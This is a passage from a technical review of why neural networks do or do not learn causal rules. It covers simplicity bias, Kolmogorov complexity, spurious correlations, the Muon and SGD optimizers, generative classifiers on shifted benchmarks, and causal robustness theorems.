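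Limiting the amount of training data, which Marty and colleagues propose to keep a network from learning environment-specific rules, would not help in that case. With fewer than 10,000 labels, the network should use the colour alone. Even where some range of training set sizes would work, finding it requires either a separate learning curve for each feature or test data from a new environment. Anyone with images from a new environment can use them to choose between models directly.

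## Kolmogorov complexity and what gradient descent finds simple

Marty and colleagues infer the length of a rule from learning curves, so their theory measures how many examples a network needs to learn the rule. The claim about causal factorizations concerns Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program. A rule with a short program can still be hard for a network to learn, so a short causal description helps a classifier only if networks also favour rules with low K.

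### Networks with random weights

Some of the evidence that they do comes from untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a small network and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 outputs specifies a function, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

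If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Instead, the probability of the r-th most common function was about $1/(89r)$, so the most common should appear in about 1% of samples. Valle Pérez and colleagues extend this pattern to all the functions and estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Their largest sample, 10 billion sets of weights, can show only the first ten or so of those orders of magnitude.

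They measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv score, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the 128 outputs in order. All the common functions had low scores, as a bound from algorithmic information theory predicts:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function f, $\tilde K(f)$ is the computable stand-in for its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound makes complex functions rare, but it also allows some functions with short programs to be ones that networks almost never compute.

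Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network with 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. More probable labellings had fewer decision boundaries near the photographs.

### How strong the bias has to be

A mild preference for simple functions isn't enough to make a random network likely to compute one, because about $2^K$ functions have complexity K. If each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, the larger number of complex functions offsets their lower probability, and the network is as likely to compute a function of complexity 120 as one of complexity 20. If the probability is proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$, complexity 120 is about 1,000 times as likely as complexity 20.

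In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They used networks with seven inputs, ten layers and tanh units, in which larger initial weights weaken the bias. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were almost equally likely. At a standard deviation of 8, complex functions dominated, even though each of the simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function.

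They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the 64 training examples, and picking one at random does no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The abstract of the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), states that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. That claim is a little stronger than the experiments support, since the distribution they found was only nearly flat.

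Training could replace this initial bias with a different one. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the result of training on m examples by multiplying the probability of each level of complexity by $(1-\epsilon)^m$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best functions at that level. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights also led to more errors on new images, but those datasets are too big for the same calculation.

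These results concern Lempel-Ziv scores more than K itself. A list of 128 outputs is so short that the additive constant in K could exceed its length.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the simplicity bias suits real problems. The no free lunch theorems state that all learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible labellings. But nearly all of those labellings are patternless, while the ones people care about mostly have patterns. This explains why networks can learn from real data. It does much less to explain which of two patterned rules a network will use, because the colour rule and the shape rule are both far simpler than a random labelling.

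### Short programs that gradient descent misses

A very short program can print parity's 128 outputs for seven inputs. It starts with 0, then seven times appends a copy of the list so far with every bit flipped. But changing any single input changes the output, so parity is as complex as possible by measures of sensitivity. Valle Pérez and colleagues used such measures alongside the Lempel-Ziv score, and noted that the measures correlate but differ in which regularities they capture.

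Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden set of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A program that computes the label needs about 100 bits to list the hidden positions, plus a fixed number of bits for the code that counts the ones. Someone who knows the form of the rule can find the positions from slightly more than 100 labelled strings by solving linear equations.

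Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the labels correlate with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. If we scale this derivative so that its average square is 1, its squared correlations with all $2^{100}$ possible parity rules add up to at most 1. Its typical correlation with the true rule is therefore at most about $2^{-50}$, or $10^{-15}$. Measuring such a weak correlation would take about $10^{30}$ examples, so in practice the gradient can't be used to find which positions matter. With short strings the correlations are large enough to detect, which is why the perceptrons in Paren's experiments could learn parity rules.

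Other learners also fail on ciphers. Cryptographers design functions that combine an input with a secret key, of perhaps 128 bits, to produce a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. Labels produced this way have a short program, made up of the key and the code for the cipher. But a learner that predicted new labels better than chance would have broken the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, no feasible method can learn the rule. A network's learning curve would stay at one bit per label, and the theory of Marty and colleagues would never predict that the network uses the rule, however many examples it had.

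### Long descriptions that gradient descent finds quickly

Conversely, a linear rule with arbitrary weights takes many bits to describe, but gradient descent learns it easily. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers, each −1 or 1, and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them is positive. A coin toss sets each weight to −1 or 1, so describing the rule takes about 10,000 bits, 100 times as many as the parity rule. Yet every input number correlates with the label, at a strength of about 0.008. A linear model that starts with all weights at zero gets about 88% of new labels right after one step of gradient descent on 100,000 examples.

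Description length still affects how many examples a learner needs. Each label carries at most one bit, so no learner can determine 10,000 arbitrary signs from fewer than 10,000 labels. But we can't predict from description length how many steps gradient descent will need, or whether it will succeed.

### Limiting the running time

One weakness of K is that it ignores running time. For example, if the label for a 60-bit number n is the n-th binary digit of π, the program is very short, but it may need far more steps than a network has layers. Time-bounded complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Unlike K, it is computable, because one can run every short enough program for t steps and check which ones print x.

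Leonid Levin's version adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{l(p)+\log_2 t(p)\}$$

A 60-bit program that runs for a million steps scores about 80. A 20-bit program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps scores 120, so the 60-bit program counts as the simpler description.

This removes rules that a network could never compute, but it doesn't help with the earlier examples. Computing the parity of 100 bits takes about 100 steps, and a cipher takes perhaps a few thousand, so both remain simple, while the linear rule still takes 10,000 bits to describe. Time-bounded complexity accounts for the steps needed to run a program, but gradient descent fails on parity because it can't find the program from examples.

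### The strength of a feature in the input

How soon a network learns a feature also depends on the feature's magnitude in the input. Suppose a pixel has the value c for one label and −c for the other, and a linear model gives it an initial weight of zero. The first step of gradient descent changes the weight by an amount proportional to c. The pixel contributes this weight times c to the output, so its contribution is proportional to $c^2$. A pixel with a tenth of the intensity therefore contributes a hundredth as much, although the program that reads it is practically the same.

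Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine strength with the balance of the training data. If $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the invariant feature, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, the network initially learns the spurious feature faster if and only if

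$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

At the start of training, the network has no information about the labels, so on average every example pushes its output equally hard towards that example's label. For the invariant feature, all these pushes add up. For the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction $\alpha$ of examples, the examples that disagree cancel some of those that agree, leaving a fraction $2\alpha-1$ of the total push. A spurious feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time therefore needs to be 1.11 times as strong as the invariant feature to be learned first, while one that agrees 60% of the time needs to be five times as strong.

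The formula assumes that the invariant feature always matches the label. In the original coloured digits, shape matches it 75% of the time and colour 85%, so the same calculation gives factors of 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour. The network then learns colour first unless shape is at least 1.4 times as strong as colour.

The proof uses an idealized, very wide network with a separate part for each feature, and it covers only the beginning of training. Fazla and Hashemi leave the strengths undefined, so the formula predicts nothing until someone measures them. They did observe the expected pattern in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. The output for the background alone grew much faster than the output for the bird alone.

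A feature's strength can also affect whether a fully trained model uses it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression where the label depends only on the invariant feature and noise. On average, ordinary regression does not rely on the spurious feature, but regression with a penalty on squared weights does to some extent. In a simple case, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the invariant feature has variance 1, the penalty is 0.1 and the data are unlimited.

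| Standard deviation of the spurious feature | Change in the prediction when it rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.17 |

A stronger feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so it incurs a lower penalty. The penalty is a kind of simplicity bias because it equals the description length of the weights in a code that gives small weights short descriptions. Here, this bias makes the model rely on the spurious feature, which it would not otherwise do. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on familiar data lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature.

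### Gradient descent and Muon

In 2020, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* showed that networks can ignore every feature except the simplest. According to Bombari and Mondelli, the paper measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes. By that measure, a hundred evenly spaced stripes are complex, although a short program can describe them. Later papers argued that networks trained with optimizers that have less simplicity bias than stochastic gradient descent also rely less on spurious features.

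Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that this depends on the data. Muon is an optimizer that rescales the directions within each update so that they all have about the same size. It trains networks quickly, and developers have used it for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, the learned strength σ of a feature with true strength s follows

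$$\sigma(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{\sigma(0)}-1\right)e^{-2st}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma(t)=\min(t^2,s)$$

The left formula is for gradient descent and the right one is for a simplified Muon. The table shows how much of each feature the network has learned when the true strengths are 4 and 1 and σ starts at 0.001 under gradient descent. The units of time differ between the two optimizers.

| Time | Strong feature, gradient descent | Weak feature, gradient descent | Strong feature, simplified Muon | Weak feature, simplified Muon |
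|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 6% | 25% |
| 1 | 43% | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Gradient descent learns the strong feature almost completely before it starts on the weak one. Simplified Muon learns both at the same rate, so it finishes the weak one first.

Dragutinović and colleagues added a single bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a location that depended on the digit, so that both the pixel and the shape determined the label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit. The network followed the shape more often than the pixel after training with SGD, but followed the pixel more often after training with Muon.

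They then varied the intensity of the pixel and measured the best accuracy each optimizer reached on images without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and Muon did better when it was bright. Listing the ten pixel locations among 784 takes about 96 bits, so the pixel rule surely has a shorter program than any rule for recognizing digits. It also predicts the training labels perfectly at every intensity. If networks chose the rule with the shortest program, they would always choose the pixel rule, but with SGD and a faint enough pixel they don't.

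### Reusing a rule

SGD tends to learn features one at a time, which can also favour sharing a mechanism between environments. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used a linear network with seven kinds of input, seven kinds of output and a shared middle layer. One underlying rule mapped four numbers to four outputs, but each kind of input encoded the numbers differently. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 combinations of input kind and output kind.

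With SGD, the network learned the common rule and answered the other 35 combinations correctly. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others. Under gradient descent, a connection used by more combinations receives a larger total update, so a shared solution grows faster than separate ones. This kind of reuse makes causal factorizations short, and here gradient descent finds it without explicitly minimizing description length.

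The effect is fragile in transformers. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The network trained with SGD did almost as well on steps of −2 as on steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon didn't. SGD also failed when they replaced the squared-error loss with cross-entropy, or when they added layer normalization or fully connected layers. Language models normally use all three, so the result is weak evidence that gradient descent finds shared mechanisms in language models.

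### Learning rates and architecture

The size of the training steps matters too. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with large steps relied more on invariant features and kept more of their accuracy with 10% to 90% of their units removed. Compressibility in this sense differs from having a short program, but the result shows that a more compressible network need not rely on a shortcut.

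Barsbey and colleagues attribute much of the effect to confident mistakes on the few examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label. With two labels, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose that 2.5% of the examples conflict with the spurious feature. If the network gives 60% probability to whichever label the spurious feature suggests, the conflicting examples supply about 4% of the total contribution. If it gives 99%, they supply about 72%, because each of the other examples then contributes very little. Larger steps can produce such confidence earlier.

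This explanation requires that the invariant feature can correct the mistakes. In the paper's datasets, only the invariant feature predicted the label perfectly. In the original coloured digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so large steps probably would not help in the same way.

Architecture also changes what counts as simple. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of small networks depends on their activation functions and the weights in their normalization layers, according to Chang, Wang and Sun's *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025). Chang and colleagues applied this finding to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They measured simplicity bias as a model's sensitivity to coarse patterns divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoother activation functions raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in one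 model, and smaller normalization weights raised it from 2.64 to 3.31 in another.

In their experiments, models with a stronger bias tended to do better on images from new settings, while more complex models better resisted images altered to fool them. But a pattern can consist entirely of fine detail and still have a very short program, as a fine checkerboard does.

### What a causal rule needs besides a short program

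Gradient descent can find a short causal description only if the network can compute the mechanism in a single pass and parts of the mechanism help predict the label before the rest are learned. Digit shapes meet the second condition because a rough outline already rules out some digits. A barcode is valid if a weighted sum of its digits is divisible by 10. That rule takes one line of code to check, but it fails the second condition because no single digit gives any information about validity. If most of the invalid barcodes in a training set came from a printer that left a smear, a network would probably learn to detect the smear before it learned the rule.

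The invariant feature must also be strong enough in the input for the network to learn it early, or the training data must include enough examples where the spurious feature fails. On an X-ray, for example, a tumour may be faint while the hospital's printed marker is bright. If the description is short because it reuses a mechanism, the optimizer and architecture must also favour reusing it. The independence of mechanisms guarantees none of these conditions.

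## Generative and discriminative training

A classifier trained only to predict labels can rely on the first predictive feature it learns, such as a bright pixel or the colour of a digit. If it also had to model the images, it would have to account for the shapes. Its training objective would then be closer to the length of a joint code for images and labels, and causal factorizations can give the shortest such code.

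Discriminative training fits $P(y|x)$, the distribution of the label given the input. Generative training fits the distribution of the inputs, either without the label, $P(x)$, or separately for each label, $P(x|y)$. Bayes' rule turns a model of $P(x|y)$ into a classifier that chooses the label with the largest $P(x|y)P(y)$.

An input and its label take the same number of bits whichever comes first:

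$$-\log_2 P(y)-\log_2 P(x\mid y)=-\log_2 P(x)-\log_2 P(y\mid x)$$

The factorizations $P(y)P(x|y)$ and $P(x)P(y|x)$ both encode the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. A generative classifier models the first, which is the causal factorization if the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. If the input causes the label, the second is the causal factorization.

### What unlabelled inputs can add

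Semi-supervised learning uses extra unlabeled inputs to improve an estimate of $P(y|x)$. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues argued from the independence of causal mechanisms that this should help in anticausal prediction but not in causal prediction.

Suppose that a blood marker averages 7 in healthy people and 13 in patients, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, and that half of the people tested are patients. This is the earlier two-hump example, with the disease as the cause. Many unlabelled measurements reveal both humps, and so also the midpoint and steepness of the S-curve that gives the probability of disease for each measurement. Labels are needed only to identify which hump belongs to the patients. One labelled person identifies it correctly about 93% of the time, and a majority vote of three does so about 99% of the time. In terms of description length, the unlabelled data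 supply the two numbers that $P(x)$ and $P(y|x)$ share.

If the input were the dose of a drug and the label were whether the patient recovered, we would learn nothing about how the drug works from the doses that doctors prescribe.

The blood test also depends on knowing that each group follows a bell curve. Semi-supervised methods usually make similar assumptions, such as that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. In co-training, two classifiers that use different features learn from each other's guesses. Schölkopf and colleagues note that a well-known theorem on this method assumes that the two sets of features are independent given the label. We would expect this independence if the label causes both sets and nothing else connects them.

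The 2012 paper tested the prediction on published results. In a benchmark with eight datasets and 100 labelled examples each, semi-supervised methods did not significantly improve accuracy on the only causal dataset but helped on most of the others. In a collection of 26 datasets, self-training, which adds a classifier's own predictions to its training labels, did not help on the three causal datasets but helped on several anticausal ones. For regression, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

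The evidence is suggestive but limited. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value the test can give, so the p-value doesn't show whether a consistent benefit is small or large. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the datasets themselves and call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective. According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the three causal datasets in the larger collection concern a balance scale, a chess endgame and sites where cells cut genetic sequences. The laws of mechanics and the rules of chess determine the labels in the first two, so they are unusual prediction problems. Jin and colleagues later collected results for language tasks, which are more persuasive because they cover many more comparisons.

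The argument is also about the true $P(y|x)$, which a learner may be unable to represent. Someone who fits a straight line to a curved relation can use unlabelled inputs to make the line most accurate where most inputs fall, even if the inputs are causes of $y$.

When the inputs include both causes and effects of the label, the distribution of the causes should still not help predict the label, but the distribution of the effects given the causes may. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) separates cause and effect features in this way. One could therefore model the joint distribution of the label and its effects given its causes, without using any capacity to model the causes themselves.

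### Fitting the mechanism and inverting it

For anticausal prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling the mechanism $P(x|y)$ and then applying Bayes' rule. Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu give similar advice for regression in *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016). In their example, the cause C is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the effect E is C plus an error between −0.5 and 0.5. Fitting C directly by least squares gives the prediction E/2 + 0.25, while fitting E as a function of C and inverting the result gives E.

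Blöbaum and colleagues prefer the inverted prediction because it reflects the true relation. But it is the worse predictor on familiar data, with an average squared error of 0.083 against 0.042. If C instead takes a fixed value c in a new environment, the direct prediction has an error of

$$\left(\frac{c}{2}-\frac{1}{4}\right)^2+\frac{1}{48}$$

and the inverted one still has an error of 0.083. The inverted prediction is therefore better exactly when c is below 0 or above 1, outside the range in which the direct prediction was fitted. At c = 2, the direct prediction's error is 0.58.

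*Discriminative and Generative Models in Causal and Anticausal Settings* (Blöbaum, Shimizu and Washio, 2015) examines generative and discriminative classifiers in both settings. Blöbaum's thesis, *Study on Asymmetries in Causal and Anticausal Predictions* (2019), explains the difference in their accuracy by whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

In *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors*, Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) connect causal direction to two standard classification methods. They start from the averages, variances and covariances of two features and a binary label, then choose the distribution that assumes as little else as possible, working from causes to effects. If the features cause the label, the result is logistic regression, a discriminative method. If the label causes the features, the result is linear discriminant analysis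 (LDA), a generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. When all the covariances are known, both methods draw boundaries with the same slope. The boundaries can differ when some covariances are missing, for example when no hospital measured both features.

Knowing the mechanism can also replace learning the reverse relation. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) considers a deterministic mechanism with finitely many possible causes. Given the mechanism, one can try each cause until one produces the observed effect, and this works for effects that never occurred in training. Learning the mechanism may still be hard.

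### Generative classifiers on shifted data

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested modern generative models as classifiers. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image given its label. To classify a new image, they added noise to it many times, had the model predict the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each began with a marker for the label, then classified a new comment by choosing the label under which it would take the fewest bits to encode.

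The five benchmarks are Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird; CelebA, where few blond people are men; Camelyon, where the test slides of tissue come from a new hospital; FMoW, where the test satellite images show the same regions as in training but come from other years; and CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments. In the table, "hard cases" means the new hospital for Camelyon, the region with the lowest accuracy for FMoW, and the group with the lowest accuracy for the others. The best discriminative result is the highest of four methods, three of which are designed to reduce reliance on spurious features.

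| Benchmark | Familiar data, ordinary training | Familiar data, generative | Hard cases, ordinary training | Hard cases, best discriminative | Hard cases, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
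| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on the hard cases in all five benchmarks, although by only half a point on CelebA. On CivilComments they gained 3 points on the hard cases and lost about 11 on familiar comments. Li and colleagues also found that, on CelebA and CivilComments, generative classifiers did better on hard cases than discriminative ones with the same accuracy on familiar data. The same pattern appeared on two other photograph datasets. For the diffusion models, the data points in this comparison come from successive stages of one training run, so they are not independent replications.

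The gap on Waterbirds is large partly because Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch. Discriminative methods that start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, usually score far above 33% on the hard cases. The diffusion models did use a pretrained network to compress the images. Replacing it with a simple encoder fitted to each dataset reduced accuracy on the hard cases of Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised accuracy on Camelyon from 90.8% to 93.8%. A generative model 5.5 times as large did worse at the new Camelyon hospital, probably because it overfitted.

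The diffusion classifier needs a lot of computation. For a two-label task, it runs its network 200 times per image, and that network has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest discriminative one. With the 62 labels of FMoW, it takes about 8,200 runs per image. Li and colleagues call this amount of computation impractically high. The text classifier needs only one run per label.

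### Why modelling the inputs helped

Li and colleagues propose that a discriminative network stops learning from examples that a spurious feature already classifies correctly and confidently, while a generative model always has more of the input to learn. On CivilComments, the gradients from the majority of examples soon vanished in the discriminative network, but stayed about as large as those from the minority in the generative one. This fits the explanation, but large gradients don't show that a generative network is learning the invariant feature, since they could come from learning other details of the input.

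A comparison with the same architecture and number of parameters is more informative.

| What the network models on CivilComments | Familiar comments | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Label given text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Text, then label given text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Text given label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Modelling the text without the label did not help. The last two rows also cover the same pairs of text and label, so with ideal models their joint codes would be equally long. The benefit therefore can't come just from using a joint code.

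The generative classifier's advantage doesn't come from following the causal order either. The people who labelled the comments read the text before judging it, so the text arguably causes the label. Modelling the text first and then the label given the text follows this order, but did no better than ordinary training. The generative classifier models the label first and then the text given the label, and it did much better on the hard cases.

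Li and colleagues use a simpler setting to show when generative training helps. The label y is −1 or 1. An invariant feature equals y plus normal noise, and a spurious feature has the sign of y 90% of the time. About a thousand other features are noise. When the invariant feature's noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, LDA barely used the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it. At a standard deviation of 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and hard cases.

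We can work out why for unlimited data. LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance within a class. On a typical example, the spurious feature has 5% as much influence as the invariant one if the noise is 0.15, but 80% if the noise is 0.6. At a noise of 0.6, LDA correctly classifies only 63% of the examples with a misleading spurious feature. The best predictor for the training distribution would get 84% of them right, and the invariant feature alone would get 95%. LDA does worse than the best predictor because it fits a bell curve to the spurious feature, which has only two values, and this makes the feature look twice as informative as it is.

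Generative classifiers tend to favour features that vary little within each class. This helps when the invariant feature is the more consistent one, as Li and colleagues assume. In the coloured digits, colour agrees with the label more often than shape does, so even a perfect generative model of the pooled training data would rely more on colour than on shape.

### What likelihood leaves open

Generative training minimizes the number of bits needed to encode the inputs, and the label accounts for very few of them. Good generative models use roughly 3 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 9,000 bits in total. The label is one of ten, so knowing it can shorten the code by at most 3.3 bits. A model that ignored the label could therefore come within 0.04% of the best code length and still classify no better than guessing. A tiny improvement in modelling the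 texture of grass would shorten the code more than learning to tell a horse from a deer.

A generative classifier can also classify well while generating poor images. Li and colleagues point out that one can mix a good generative classifier with any fixed distribution of images that doesn't depend on the label. If the labels are equally common, its classifications stay the same, but the images it generates can become arbitrarily bad. In practice, though, accuracy and loss on new images tended to improve together during training. On CelebA, the classifier reached 90% accuracy while the faces it generated were still visibly flawed.

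Other results are mixed. Ethan Fetaya and colleagues reported in 2020 that generative classifiers could resist deliberately altered images of digits but lost this resistance on CIFAR-10, which they linked to training by likelihood. This is only indirect evidence about spurious features, because resisting altered images is a different problem from coping with a new hospital. In text, Dani Yogatama and colleagues found in 2017 that generative recurrent networks learned from fewer examples than discriminative ones but made more errors when data was plentiful. The loss of accuracy on familiar comments in CivilComments fits that pattern.

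Likelihood can't distinguish two models that compute the same distribution. In an example from Liang and colleagues, one such model stores a shared mechanism once and the other computes everything with a single complicated network. Only the models' lengths, or the effect of editing the stored mechanism, can distinguish them.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes a related distinction between generative and causal models. A model that produces a handwritten letter one pixel at a time is generative but not causal, because people don't write that way. The paper contrasts it with a model that composes letters from pen strokes, which is closer to how people write.

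### Training modules separately

Since likelihood doesn't guarantee separate mechanisms, one can build the separation into training. Giambattista Parascandolo and colleagues did this in 2018 with ten unknown transformations of handwritten digits, such as shifting the digit, inverting its contrast or adding noise. Several networks, called experts, each tried to undo the transformation of a given image. Another network scored how much each result looked like an ordinary digit, and only the expert with the highest score learned from that image. Each expert came to specialize in undoing one transformation, although the images weren't labeled with their transformations. The experts also worked on letters from various alphabets, which weren't in the training data.

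The competition works because each image has undergone one transformation, so one expert can repair it alone. When several mechanisms jointly produce an outcome, gradient descent tends to adjust all of them. Suppose a microphone doubles a signal $x$ and an amplifier passes it on unchanged. A model predicts the output as $abx$, with $a=2$ for the microphone and $b=1$ for the amplifier. Someone then turns the amplifier up so that it triples its input, and the model learns from the new outputs.

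The correct update leaves a at 2 and raises b to 3. But the gradient for a is proportional to b and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so small steps keep $a^2-b^2$ constant. The model ends with a at about 2.77 and b at about 2.16. It predicts the new outputs perfectly, but for the same microphone attached to an amplifier with a known gain of 1, it predicts a signal 2.77 times as strong instead of twice as strong. A joint code would have avoided this error if the data included the signal between the two devices, because the model could then have fitted each device to its own output.

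In 2021, Michael Chang and colleagues gave a general account of this coupling in systems that learn sequences of decisions from rewards. They call a learning method modular if the feedback for different decisions shares no algorithmic information beyond what the decisions already had in common. They proved that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, aren't modular. Some methods that learn the value of each action from the next step alone are modular, provided the sequence of decisions contains no cycles. In their experiments, these methods needed less data when a new task required changing only a few decisions. So even if mechanisms in the world are independent and a learner has a separate part for each, training may not keep those parts independent.

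### The conjecture about language models

Language models learn by predicting the next word, which amounts to generative training on text. Liang and colleagues suggest that compressing text from many contexts might lead such models to store general rules once and reuse them. In their example of falling objects, a model that compressed the internet optimally would store "on Earth" as the condition and the acceleration as the result, even though nobody had run an experiment on either. The rule would be an example of algorithmic causality because it runs only from condition to result.

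They present this as a hypothesis, and their own simulations involve no language models. Their argument also relies on a term for the length of the model, which the ordinary training objective does not contain. Finite data and a limited number of parameters might have a similar effect, as might gradient descent's tendency to strengthen connections that many inputs use. But in the transformer experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues, that tendency disappeared after they added standard components of language models.

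Studies of trained models give some support to the idea of reuse. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computations of one of its language models and found features that represent the same concept in several languages. A larger model shared more of its features between languages than a smaller one. This shows that a language model can store something once and use it in many contexts, but the shared concepts aren't causal mechanisms.

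Other findings count against the conjecture. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist, and its performance fell sharply when they added detours. An accurate map would have been a shorter description of the routes than this incoherent one, and it would have handled the detours.

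Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained language models on sentences about invented people in which the name always came before the description. The models could then give the description for a name but mostly failed to give the name for a description. They had learned a rule in only one direction because of the word order, yet by the definition of algorithmic causality the name would cause the description. Texts often mention effects before causes, as in "the street is wet because it rained", so the order in which a language model predicts words is a poor guide to causal order.

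### When robustness requires a causal model

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem about agents that make good decisions under a wide range of changes to their environment. They showed that anyone who observed such an agent's decisions could work out the causal graph and its mechanisms for all the variables that affect the agent's payoff.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an agent wins a euro for betting correctly on whether a street is wet. We tell it that there is no rain but that someone will hose the street with probability $q$. If $w$ is the probability that a street is wet without rain or hosing, the street is wet with probability $q+(1-q)w$, and an optimal agent switches its bet from dry to wet when this probability passes one half. If it switches at $q = 37.5\%$, then $w$ must be 20%. Repeating this with rain gives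 the other half of the mechanism, the probability that a street is wet when it rains. If the agent bets on rain instead, hosing the street shouldn't change its bet, because the street doesn't affect the rain. An agent that had learned only that wet streets go with rain would change its bet and lose money.

The theorem requires the agent to be optimal under every such change, including random mixtures of changes, and to know which change has taken place. An agent that is only nearly optimal reveals an approximate causal model, which becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink. The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its payoff, which is true of betting and classification but not of driving a car. The best decision must also depend on how those variables are distributed, since an agent that should always make the same bet reveals nothing. Even under these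 conditions, the result holds only for almost all environments, because effects can cancel exactly.

Most classifiers don't come close to meeting these conditions. A network that classifies the coloured digits receives only an image, with no indication that the colours have been reversed. It could do well in every environment where colour is reliable, yet its predictions might reveal nothing about which variable causes which. The theorem also concerns what an observer can infer from an agent's decisions, so the agent could still compute those decisions with one network that has no separate part for each mechanism.
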